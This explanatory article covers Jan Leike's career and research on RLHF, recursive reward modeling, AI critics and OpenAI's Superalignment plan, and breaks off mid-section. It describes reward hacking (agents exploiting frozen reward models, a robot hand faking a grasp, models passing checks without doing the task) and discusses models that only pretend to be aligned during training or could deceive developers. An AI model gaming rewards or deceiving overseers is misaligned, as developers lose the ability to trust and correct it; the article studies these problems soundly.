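# Jan Leike's influence on AI alignment: learning from human feedback, scalable oversight and superalignment

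## Who Jan Leike is and the problem he works on

Jan Leike (born 1986 or 1987) is a machine-learning researcher who works on AI alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend, including when nobody is checking. He has worked on it first at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, then at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and then at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. At DeepMind he helped develop a way of training AI on human preferences that OpenAI later used in building ChatGPT. He also worked on using AI systems to help people judge other AI systems, and in 2023 he became co-leader of OpenAI's Superalignment team, whose task was to align AI much smarter than people. The team studied weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong AI model learns from a weaker model's answers and outperforms the weaker model.

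### Career

Leike took his first degree at the University of Freiburg in Germany and then a master's in computer science, according to Wikipedia's *Jan Leike*. He did his doctorate at the Australian National University under Marcus Hutter, who is best known for AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent. Leike worked on a closely related subject, the theory of reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number that rates the result (the reward), and adjusts its behavior to increase its total reward. A program that learns chess this way might receive 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), is about how well a learner can do in a world it sees only in part. This kind of theory takes the reward as given, whereas much of Leike's later work concerns where the reward should come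 from.

He spent six months as a postdoctoral fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research center that studied large-scale risks, then joined DeepMind to do experimental work on AI safety. He collaborated there with Shane Legg, one of the company's founders. In 2021 he moved to OpenAI, where he worked on InstructGPT, ChatGPT and the alignment of GPT-4.

In July 2023 OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist. The team aimed to solve alignment for superintelligent AI within four years by first building a trustworthy AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, according to an interview with Leike that month on the podcast AXRP (episode 24, 2023). OpenAI promised the team a fifth of its computing power.

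Leike resigned in May 2024, less than a year later. He wrote on X that his team had struggled to get the computing power it needed and that OpenAI's "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thanked him and did not contest the complaint. According to TIME's *Jan Leike* (2024), Altman replied that the company was committed to doing more. In August 2024 he said OpenAI would give at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the company.

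The two 20% figures are easy to confuse. TIME describes the 2023 promise as 20% of OpenAI's total computing resources, but the company's own wording covered only 20% of what it had secured up to that date. OpenAI was buying computing power quickly, so that amount would have become a smaller share of its total each year. Altman's later figure was a share of a larger total, but it was for "safety efforts", which include far more than research on superintelligence, and by then OpenAI had disbanded the Superalignment team. His August statement therefore does not settle whether Leike's team ever received what OpenAI had promised it. Leike is one party to the dispute, though he was the person best placed to know how much computing power his team had.

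Later in May he joined Anthropic. In his announcement, quoted in The Verge's *OpenAI researcher who resigned over safety concerns joins Anthropic*, he named three topics: scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and automated alignment research. All three continued his work at OpenAI.

It is unclear whether Leike currently leads or co-leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team. In the March 2025 version of his homepage, he writes that he co-leads it. *Jan Leike*, his undated mentor profile at MATS, a training program for new alignment researchers, has the same wording. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, from 2026, describes him as leading the team and his colleague Evan Hubinger as leading alignment stress-testing, a narrower role.

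In September 2026 a researcher named Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic, and Hubinger replied to him on X. Covering the resignation, Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, wrote that Hubinger "leads alignment science" at the company. So did Hopkins (2026), in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, a commentator's newsletter. Ali (2026), writing on the same day as both, called him the current head of Alignment Stress-Testing, which matches Transformer's description. Hubinger may have taken over Alignment Science during 2026, he and Leike may share the post, or reporters may have overstated his title. Leike led or co-led Alignment Science into 2026, but reports conflict about who has led it since.

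### The problem

A designer can reward a reinforcement learner for winning at chess because the rules determine who has won. Most tasks people want AI to do have no such rule. For example, a tenant might ask a chatbot how to get her deposit back from a landlord who has stopped answering. A helpful answer gets the law right, fits her circumstances and tells her what to do first. The chatbot's designer wants to reward such answers but can't write a formula that identifies them.

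A chatbot of this kind runs on a language model, a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict which words come next. A model that only predicts text may follow a tenant's question with another tenant's question instead of advice, because text on the internet often does. Developers therefore train the model further on a smaller, more specific task, which is called fine-tuning. One way to do this is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes an answer, something scores it, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. This cycle repeats many thousands of times.

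What the model learns then depends on the score. The designer might notice that good legal answers tend to be thorough and reward length, in which case the model learns to pad its answers. If she rewards references to statutes instead, the model learns to add them whether or not they apply, and even cites some laws that do not exist. Both scores looked sensible beforehand because length and references do go together with quality in answers by people who are trying to help, but training breaks that connection. Suppose a score badly overrates three out of a thousand possible answers. Anyone who tests it on a few random answers will almost certainly miss the fault, while a procedure that looks for the highest score will tend to end up at one of the three. The better the procedure is at finding high scores, the more reliably it finds the mistakes. Researchers call this gaming the reward, or reward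 hacking. It requires only a gap between the score and what the designer meant, not a wish to cheat on the system's part.

An obvious remedy is to replace the formula with people's judgment. If the tenant can recognize a helpful answer, her rating can serve as the score. This is the idea behind reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that made Leike's early reputation. It works well for many requests. But the tenant can judge only what she can see. She can tell that an answer is clear and polite, though probably not that its filing deadline comes from another country's law. If she prefers confident wrong answers to hesitant right ones, training on her ratings will produce more confident wrong answers.

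A housing lawyer would catch the error in a minute, so the designer can hire lawyers to check answers to this question. Hiring experts stops working as the work gets harder. An AI system that reviews four hundred contracts overnight, or writes a program of fifty thousand lines, produces more than an expert can check in a reasonable time, and even an expert who does check may miss a subtle flaw. Once people can no longer tell good work from bad, their ratings reward whatever looks good. This is the same fault as with the count of statutes, except that the designer can no longer notice it. With the word count, she could read a padded answer and see that something had gone wrong.

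Leike describes "the hard problem of alignment" as how to train AI to follow human intent on "tasks that are difficult for humans to evaluate directly." In response, he has worked most on a family of methods called scalable oversight. According to TIME, the aim is to enable people to give AI models better feedback on complex tasks, so that they can still guide systems whose work they do not fully understand. In the contract example, a second AI system might point the lawyer to the eleven clauses most likely to contain a mistake. Much of the research concerns whether the lawyer can trust that second system.

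Researchers disagree about how much of the alignment problem this hard part is. One reason for optimism is that language models absorb much about human values from their training text. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, formerly of the safety organization FAR.AI, told Transformer that models come out of this first training with a fairly innate understanding of those values. He gave up speculative alignment work because he expects current strategies to be enough. Another reason for optimism is that AI companies release one model after another and can learn from each. Leike accepts this second argument, saying that "we can evolve our mitigations and safeguards incrementally with our models." Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of the danger, still fears that there will be too little time for such trial and error.

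Leike draws a more cautious conclusion than Garriga-Alonso from much the same observations. He told Transformer that researchers were still doing alignment "on easy mode," because models were not yet really superhuman. If he is right, success with past models is weak evidence about future ones, because human feedback should fail when people can't check a model's work, and they could still check most of it. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, has found basic scalable oversight more effective than he expected, but he too thinks that many methods will begin to fail once models are far more capable than people. Stanciuc reported that Hubinger went further in his September 2026 reply to Coxon, writing that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence."

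### Public recognition

TIME named Leike one of the hundred most influential people in AI in 2023 and 2024. The first listing appeared in September 2023, when he co-led the Superalignment team that OpenAI had announced two months earlier.

In the 2024 entry, the reporter Harry Booth credits Leike with leading the most ambitious of OpenAI's three safety teams and helping to lead alignment work at Anthropic. Booth singles out scalable oversight as the area in which Leike himself saw the most progress. About half of the entry covers Leike's departure from OpenAI and Altman's responses to it. Booth does not mention InstructGPT or RLHF, which later researchers have taken up most widely.

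Lists like these are good evidence of a researcher's standing but poor evidence of influence, meaning what other people did differently because of him. Editors who follow the industry chose Leike two years running, and he changed employers in between, so the recognition did not depend on his post at OpenAI. But editors choose the names by judgement, and a public quarrel with a famous company makes a researcher more newsworthy without making the research more useful. TIME also disclosed below the entry that it has a licensing agreement with OpenAI, and that Salesforce, whose chief executive co-chairs TIME, has invested in Anthropic. Nothing suggests that either tie affected the choice of Leike.

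### Whose work it is

Leike's research record is also difficult to interpret because most of the papers have many authors. The publications he selects for his homepage range from his thesis, which he wrote alone, to the 2022 InstructGPT paper, on which he is nineteenth of twenty authors. They also include the 2018 paper that set out a research program for reward modeling, on which he is first of six authors, and the 2017 paper about learning from human preferences, on which he is second of six, after Paul Christiano. More recent work has even larger teams. ML Anthology's *Leike, Jan* lists 22 publications, including a 2026 paper on defending models against misuse on which he is twenty-fourth of 27 authors.

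By convention in machine learning, the people listed first on a paper did most of the hands-on work, and those listed last often supervised it. Being nineteenth of twenty could therefore mean a senior role or a minor one. Sometimes the position carries no information. Leike is tenth of twelve on the weak-to-strong generalization paper because the last seven names, from Aschenbrenner to Wu, are in alphabetical order.

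Evidence of leadership comes from job titles and from what people say about who set the direction. Leike writes that he "prototyped" RLHF at DeepMind, "developed" OpenAI's approach to alignment research, and co-authored the Superalignment team's research roadmap. For InstructGPT and ChatGPT, he claims only to have been "involved in the development." This is a fairly careful account, but it is his own, and his MATS profile repeats it almost word for word, so the profile is not an independent source. Even when someone's leadership is well documented, it is hard to determine how much credit they deserve. Someone who hires the team and argues for its computing budget may matter more to a result than anyone who ran the experiments, or the team might have found the same thing under somebody else.

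Another kind of evidence is whether other researchers later adopted the work. This is the hardest kind to fake, because a company doesn't rebuild its training around a method just to please its inventors. But adoption is better evidence of a method's influence than of any one person's. OpenAI's use of preference learning in ChatGPT is strong evidence that the 2017 paper mattered, but we can learn little from it about which of the paper's six authors mattered most.

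## From preference learning at DeepMind to InstructGPT and ChatGPT

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained a reinforcement learner on human judgment by training a second program to predict people's ratings. The second program did almost all of the rating, because a learner may need thousands of hours of play to learn one Atari game, more than people could watch and rate themselves.

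### Learning a reward from comparisons

The learner, or agent, begins by acting more or less at random in a game or a simulated robot body. The software cuts its behavior into clips of one to two seconds and shows them in pairs to a person, who picks the clip that looks closer to the goal, marks the two as equally good, or skips the pair if she can't compare them. A neural network called the reward model learns from her choices to score each moment of behavior, so that the clips she chose get higher totals than those she rejected. Meanwhile, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the agent to collect as much of this predicted reward as possible. As the agent improves, people compare clips of its new behavior, and the reward model keeps learning.

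The team asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently. But a comparison is not a number, so the reward model needs a rule that connects the two. If *a* and *b* are the total predicted rewards of clips A and B, the rule is:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

The predicted chance that a person prefers A depends only on the difference between the totals. It is 50% if the totals are equal, 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73%, if A leads by 1, and about 95% if A leads by 3. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published this model of choice in 1952. Elo ratings in chess similarly use the gap in points between two players to predict how often the stronger one wins.

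Training adjusts the reward model to make people's choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the person's choice. If the model assigned clip A a 73% chance of being chosen, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if she picks B, so surprising choices change the model more. People sometimes make mistakes even when the right answer is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that any given choice was random, which stops the predicted probability from exceeding 95%.

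### What the 2017 experiments found

The team tried the method on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. Each has a built-in score, which the researchers hid from the agent and used to measure its performance. On the robotics tasks, an agent trained with 700 comparisons did nearly as well as one that could see the score. Human choices were usually only slightly less effective than simulated choices computed from the score.

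Atari games were harder, and the results varied widely. Contractors made about 5,500 comparisons per game. In the driving game Enduro, an agent trained on human feedback beat one trained on the real score with the same kind of algorithm, because people rewarded any progress toward passing another car. In Q*bert, the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In Breakout and Space Invaders, even agents trained on error-free simulated comparisons never matched those trained on the real score.

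The method is most useful for tasks that have no score. With 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright each time. A reward formula for that seems hard to write. But the researchers gave this feedback themselves, so the backflip is weaker evidence that untrained people can teach such behavior.

The experiments also showed that the method was affordable. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did. For one Atari game, Christiano and colleagues estimated that the labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage and the computing about $25.

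When the team collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model learned only part of what people wanted, a failure that recurred in later work. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless, repetitive volleys.

### Exploiting a learned reward

A year later, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, studied games in which preferences alone do not work. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent that moves at random almost never reaches anything worth preferring, so it learns little from people's comparisons. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), they first trained the agent to imitate recordings of human play and then improved it with comparisons. The combination beat pure imitation in seven of nine games and exceeded human performance in two. Demonstrations typically halved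 the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

Most of these runs used simulated choices, and real people often did worse. Some contractors seem to have tried to steer the agent by favoring clips where it appeared to explore in a promising direction. This created "reward pits," in which the agent repeated the same fruitless behavior.

The researchers also took reward models from successful runs, froze them, and used them to train new agents from scratch. In three games (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye), the predicted reward rose while the true score collapsed, because the new agents had found behavior that the reward model overrated. Hand-written scores are open to the same reward hacking, so learning the score from people does not remove the problem. Ibarz and colleagues saw persistent hacking only with frozen models. When people kept comparing clips during training,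 they marked down each exploit once it became common. This works only if people can see that something has gone wrong, which is easy in an Atari game.

### From games to summaries

OpenAI applied the method to language. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts. Christiano led the team, and Leike, then at DeepMind, was not an author. In an earlier OpenAI project, labelers had liked summaries that the researchers thought were poor. The new team therefore gave labelers detailed instructions and regular feedback, until they agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 73% agreement among the researchers themselves.

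The team collected 64,832 comparisons. Labelers preferred summaries from a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) to the Reddit users' own summaries 61% of the time. The rate was 43% for a model ten times as large that was trained only to imitate human summaries. Part of the gain came from the feedback-trained models writing longer summaries, and correcting for length lowered their preference rates by about five percentage points.

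Stiennon and colleagues then measured how much they could optimize summaries against a reward model before it failed. They trained a series of models, to different degrees, to maximize the predicted reward. Light training improved the summaries. With harder training, the predicted reward kept rising while labelers liked the summaries less, until the reward model gave higher scores to the summaries that people thought were worse.

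### InstructGPT

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the method from summaries to nearly any request a customer might make. They started from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which predicted text well but often failed to follow instructions. About 40 contractors supplied the human judgment.

The contractors first wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. They then ranked four to nine model-written answers for each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking used their time efficiently, since a ranking of nine answers contains 36 comparisons. A reward model learned from these comparisons using the same formula as in 2017. Reinforcement learning then trained the imitation model to score well under the reward model on 31,000 prompts, which needed no human labels.

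To keep the model from exploiting the reward model, the team subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the imitation model:

reward = reward model's score − β × log(p_new / p_start)

Here p_new is the probability that the model in training gives to its answer, p_start is the probability that the imitation model would have given it, and β is a constant that sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made an answer ten times as likely, the penalty is 2.3β. When the reward model overrates a bizarre answer, the imitation model would usually have given that answer a very low probability, so the penalty is large.

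Labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labelers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 was given a prompt designed to make it follow instructions. On tasks such as summarization, where the answer should only use information from the supplied text, InstructGPT made up facts about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%).

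OpenAI had not trained GPT-3 to follow instructions, so outperforming it was fairly easy. Comparing InstructGPT with the imitation model is a better test of what reinforcement learning added. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter imitation model about 73% of the time. Labelers who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the labelers who had.

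The training made InstructGPT worse than GPT-3 at some standard tests of reading comprehension, common sense and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues call such a loss an "alignment tax" and worry that a high one would give developers a reason to leave their models unaligned. Mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the reinforcement learning removed most of the loss, though InstructGPT still did worse than GPT-3 in translation and on two reading tests. The reinforcement learning needed little computing power, less than 2% of what GPT-3's original training had used.

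InstructGPT also hedged in some answers. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it listed several theories and said there was no hard scientific evidence for any of them. The researchers suspect that it learned to hedge because they had told labelers to reward humility.

### ChatGPT

ChatGPT, released in November 2022, used "the same methods as InstructGPT," according to OpenAI (2022), with slightly different data. Human trainers wrote both the user's and the assistant's sides of conversations, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these conversations with the InstructGPT data, which it had converted into dialogue. Trainers then ranked alternative replies, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings and ran several rounds of reinforcement learning. It started from a newer model in the GPT-3.5 series.

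OpenAI blamed ChatGPT's wordiness partly on trainers who preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive, and partly on over-optimization, a known problem for which it cited the summarization work. It also acknowledged that its reinforcement learning had "no source of truth," so the model could learn to write plausible but wrong answers.

### Who deserves the credit

Leike writes that he "prototyped" RLHF at DeepMind. Others name Christiano as its inventor. Patel (2026) writes in the introduction to *Paul Christiano*, a podcast interview from November, that Christiano "invented RLHF" at OpenAI, but says aloud that Christiano "helped invent" it.

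Leike helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback only in a qualified sense, because researchers had published work on learning from human ratings and rankings for years before 2017. Christiano, Leike and their co-authors write that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as papers by Riad Akrour and colleagues from 2012 and 2014. Those papers dealt with small problems and relied on hand-chosen features. The 2017 team made the approach work with deep neural networks on much harder tasks, at a cost others could afford. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) credits the 2017 paper with popularizing the method.

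Within that team, Christiano has a stronger claim to the idea than Leike. He is the first author, and in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023) he dates his first post on the topic to 2015. Leike is listed first among the three DeepMind authors. "Prototyped" fits his position, since someone can build an early working version of an idea that is partly or wholly another person's.

Leike at first had little to do with the move to language. Christiano recalls trying a language prototype in mid-2017 and credits Geoffrey Irving, then at OpenAI, with starting a larger effort in 2018. When Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021, Leike took over his team. A footnote in the InstructGPT paper names him and Ryan Lowe as the team leads, and he is one of nine people marked as primary authors. His place near the end of the author list therefore reflects seniority. However, Lowe is the corresponding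 author, and according to Christiano, Lowe ultimately led applying the research to OpenAI's products.

Leike appears to have played a smaller part in ChatGPT. OpenAI's acknowledgments list 87 names, with John Schulman first and Leike forty-ninth. Christiano also believes that Schulman's team built it. Leike therefore has the strongest claim to credit for the experiments of 2017 and 2018 and for jointly leading InstructGPT, whose training method ChatGPT reused.

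### Did RLHF speed up the AI race?

RLHF makes models more useful as well as better behaved, and some people concerned about AI safety think it has sped up the AI race more than it has improved safety. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued this in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thought that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft. He guessed that this had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. ChatGPT had reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch.

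Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was free and easy to use, and because the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought training on well-written dialogues alone would have had much the same effect. He also considered RLHF nearly inevitable, since Schulman would have developed it or something equally good. He accepted that ChatGPT might have raised investment in AI by 2–5%, and estimated that without its release, powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later. He weighed this against the benefits to safety. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought that training on expensive human judgments was impractical, and the more ambitious alignment methods that interested him all depended on such training.

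Another commenter objected that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, its safety benefits would have arrived too. Christiano answered that doing things sooner and in a different way matters. That is reasonable, but it applies to RLHF's harms as well.

It is unclear how much RLHF contributed. According to *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, OpenAI trained the first InstructGPT models it offered to customers with a method similar to, but not the same as, the RLHF described in the InstructGPT paper, using the same feedback data. It released a version with full RLHF only days before ChatGPT. Christiano thought the difference between the two versions was modest, while another commenter found ChatGPT much better at conversation. But the models may have differed in other ways, so neither impression isolates the effect of RLHF.

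The 73% preference for InstructGPT over the imitation model counts against Christiano's view that imitation works "nearly as well," but it does not show how much better the answers were or whether the public would have cared. RLHF probably added to ChatGPT's appeal, but both men's estimates of what followed are guesses. Christiano was also judging his own work, as was Leike, who helped create the method and then helped lead the team that applied it to a commercial language model.

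### Technical limits

Casper and colleagues divide RLHF's problems into tractable ones, which better practice could fix, and fundamental ones, which would require something other than RLHF. In one tractable case, people watched a simulated robot hand on a flat screen as they trained it to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, which looked like grasping. Showing people more of the scene would help.

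A better view does not help when the task is too hard to judge. In a 2022 experiment that Casper and colleagues describe, people checking a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. Leike's later work on AI critics aims to address this problem.

Comparisons also don't record how much better one answer is than another. Casper and colleagues imagine an answer A that is always worth 1 and an answer B that is worth 10. People recognize B's value only 40% of the time and otherwise think it worthless, so they choose A in 60% of comparisons. Under the 2017 formula, a reward model that fits those choices scores A about 0.4 higher than B, and training favors A even though it is worth a tenth as much. More labels of the same kind would only reinforce the error.

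A single reward model also has to represent the preferences of people who disagree. In three of the main language projects, including InstructGPT, labelers agreed with each other or with the researchers between 63% and 77% of the time. Standard training treats their disagreement as noise, so the model favors the majority's preferences. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they aligned InstructGPT to their labelers' preferences and their own, rather than to human values in general.

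None of this shows how often RLHF fails in practice. Casper and colleagues note that many of these problems also affect other kinds of machine learning, and they conclude that developers should use RLHF as one safeguard among several.

### Human feedback in 2025 and 2026

Developers still train language models on human preferences, though often with different methods. *InstructionCP* (2024) describes several that need no separate reward model. One of them, Direct Preference Optimization, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry formula. Another needs only a label of good or bad for each answer. Researchers are still refining these methods, and *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) cites the 2017 paper.

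Other sources of reward have now replaced much of the work of human labelers. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model compares two answers against written principles, and a reward model learns from its choices. Human judgment enters mainly through the principles. Anthropic first used this method to make its models less harmful and kept using human comparisons to train them to be helpful.

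In mathematics and programming, software can often check an answer without human judgment. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model, released in January 2025, largely on rewards from such checks. It avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks partly because a model tends to exploit them during long training, as had happened with frozen reward models in the 2018 Atari experiments. For more general requests, which software could not check this way, DeepSeek used reward models trained on preferences.

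Automatic checks also have loopholes, since a program can pass its tests without doing what the user wanted. Patel reports that Christiano expects that better graders and fixes for reward hacking will help for the next few generations of models. But Christiano doesn't think any single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control.

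## Scalable oversight and the superalignment plan

RLHF needs people who can tell which of two answers is better. For tasks where people can't, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) proposed giving them AI assistants trained on easier tasks. The paper called this method recursive reward modeling, and it became the basis of much of Leike's work at OpenAI.

### Recursive reward modeling

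Suppose a city wants an AI system that can write a two-hundred-page report on whether to replace its water pipes. An official can't properly compare two such reports in an afternoon, but she can judge smaller jobs. She can tell whether a cited study supports a sentence in a report, so a developer can use her feedback to train an assistant that checks citations. She can also compare two summaries of a ten-page chapter, which is enough to train an assistant that summarizes. To compare whole reports, she reads the summaries, looks up the citations that the checker flagged and picks the better report. Her choices train the report writer, which can then help her judge something larger, such as a thirty-year plan for the city's water supply.

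The method assumes that for many tasks "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior." Peer reviewers, for example, can often assess a paper they could not have written. Leike and colleagues admit exceptions, such as yes-or-no questions, where checking a bare "no" can take as much work as answering the question. Asking for an explanation as well usually makes the checking easier.

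They support the assumption with an analogy from the theory of computation. Finding a round trip that visits every point on a map exactly once can take a computer an extremely long time, while checking a proposed route is quick. In ordinary human feedback, the system offers an x and a person checks whether it has the property φ, which in logical notation is a problem of the form ∃x φ(x). Adding an assistant gives ∃x ∀y φ(x, y), which can be read as "there is a report x that survives every objection y." The person only has to check the objection the assistant raises, provided that the assistant reliably raises the strongest one. Each further level of assistance adds another quantifier.

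The division of the work also has to be complete. If nobody checks whether the report's budget includes maintenance, training can push that part in any direction. Leike and colleagues left open whether one assistant's mistakes would cause larger mistakes in the next system, and warned readers not to assume that carrying out the proposal would achieve alignment. The paper describes the recursion as a version of Christiano's iterated amplification, and takes the analogy with computation from a 2018 proposal by Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei, in which AI systems debate each other before a human judge.

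### Summarizing books

OpenAI tried a form of the method on novels, in a project that Leike and Christiano managed. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) cut each book into sections and trained GPT-3 to summarize them. The model then summarized the summaries, repeating the process until one summary covered the whole book. At each level, labelers wrote example summaries or compared two of the model's attempts, looking only at the text the model had received. Above the bottom level, that text consisted of model-written summaries, so a labeler could judge a summary of a long novel without reading the novel. Each judgment would have cost over fifty times as much if labelers had read the whole book.

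For the final test, the team took the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, none of which were in the model's training data. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7 and over 15% scored 5, but its average score was well below that of the human summaries. Many of the model's summaries read like lists of events.

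Whole-book summaries also scored lower than the summaries at any single step, because errors accumulated from one level to the next, a risk raised in the 2018 paper. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand, meaning for a dance. The model was given only that passage, and its summary described a marriage proposal. A labeler working one level up would see the mistaken summary but not the passage. Training at every level also worked no better than training on the opening sections and the one summary that combined them.

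### Criticizing summaries

An assistant that points out flaws might catch such mistakes. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, with Leike as last author, trained models to criticize summaries by imitating human criticisms. Labelers then looked for as many flaws as they could in a summary. Those given eight model-written criticisms found about 50% more flaws than those without help. In summaries written by the model itself, they found a flaw in 78% of cases, compared with 54% without help.

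People who see a list of criticisms may accept bad ones, so the team also asked writers to plant a flaw that was hard to detect. Labelers found the planted flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with help. The writers judged about the same share of criticisms valid in both groups (73% and 71%), so the extra criticisms were mostly as sound as the rest. But the task took people ten minutes at most, and the largest gain was in minor flaws, so the experiment provides little evidence about work that people can't judge.

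The experiment also tested whether a model's written criticisms include the flaws it can detect. The model wrote two answers, and the researchers chose between them either by the model's estimate of the probability that each was flawed or by how serious people judged its criticisms to be. If the estimates lead to better choices than the criticisms, the model has information that its criticisms leave out. The estimates did lead to better choices for summaries, by about as much in large models as in small ones. On artificial tasks, they led to better choices for a logic puzzle but worse ones for addition and reading comprehension.

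In the AXRP interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), Leike called a large gap "very worrying", because the people relying on the assistant would then miss many problems. If the gap is small, one copy of a model should be able to expose a flaw that another copy planted. However, Saunders and colleagues point out that a model might predict that an answer is flawed because its writing style matches that of a labeler who makes more mistakes, without having found any particular flaw. Part of the gap may therefore be information that no criticism could express.

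### Finding bugs in code

The Superalignment team applied the idea to a harder and more commercially important task. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to find errors in code written by ChatGPT. Leike was again the last author, though he had left OpenAI by the time the paper appeared.

Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one. They then ranked several criticisms of the altered code, and the team used these rankings to train the critic with RLHF. The rankings were more consistent because the contractors knew which bugs a good reviewer should have found. Critics trained without the inserted bugs did much worse.

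Contractors preferred CriticGPT's reviews to human ones 63% of the time on errors that ChatGPT had made by itself. CriticGPT also caught more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers, who reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about fifty minutes on each piece of code. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the humans' shorter reviews, and secondarily to their unfamiliarity with some of the programming libraries.

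CriticGPT raised many more false alarms than people did, both invented bugs and trivial complaints. Contractors working with it raised fewer false alarms than the model alone but more than unaided contractors, and their reviews were about as thorough as the model's. The researchers could adjust how many problems CriticGPT listed, but when it found more real bugs, it also invented more. They did not know which balance would be best for training.

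In another test, the critic reviewed ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless," most of which did not involve code. When it flagged a problem, a second contractor agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When other contractors re-rated "flawless" answers without the critic's help, they gave similarly low ratings to 6% of them. The rates are not quite comparable, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, but they suggest that people were missing errors in the data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT.

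McAleese and colleagues did not test whether better reviews led to a better model. They assumed so because the full experiment cost too much, and they acknowledge that critics could add consistent errors of their own to the data. They describe their critic as only the first step of recursive reward modeling. They had not used it to help train another assistant and did not know whether that would work.

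### From a research direction to a company plan

In August 2022, between the two critic papers, Leike, Schulman and Jeff Wu published OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research*. In it, they set the company the goal of building an AI system aligned well enough to help solve the remaining alignment problems. As well as helping people judge AI, assistants would now do alignment research, which people would review.

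OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), by Leike and Sutskever, added the four-year deadline and a more definite target, a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher." OpenAI would run very many copies of it and use them to align more capable successors. The announcement divided the work of aligning the first such researcher into training, validation and a stress test:

- For training, people would use AI assistants to judge hard tasks, and would study how models carry what they learn on easy tasks over to hard ones.
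- For validation, automated searches would look for bad behavior and for signs of trouble in the model's internal workings.
- For the stress test, the team would deliberately train misaligned models and see whether its methods caught them.

Leike told Filan that validation had to stay separate from training because a model that wants to help and one that only pretends to may behave identically while being trained. A test can distinguish them only if developers don't also train the model to pass it.

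Leike wanted to automate 99% or 99.9% of the tasks in alignment research. The last few tasks matter a lot because the same number of people can support a hundred times as much research if they do 1% of the work, but only ten times as much if they do 10%. He expected the AI industry to automate engineering work such as writing and running experiments anyway. His team's job was to automate the rest, including deciding which experiments are worth running.

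### Would such a researcher already be dangerous?

Filan put a common objection to Leike. An automated alignment researcher has to be creative, make plans and thoroughly understand how AI systems go wrong. A system with those abilities may be able to deceive its developers, so they would have to solve alignment before they could safely use it to solve alignment.

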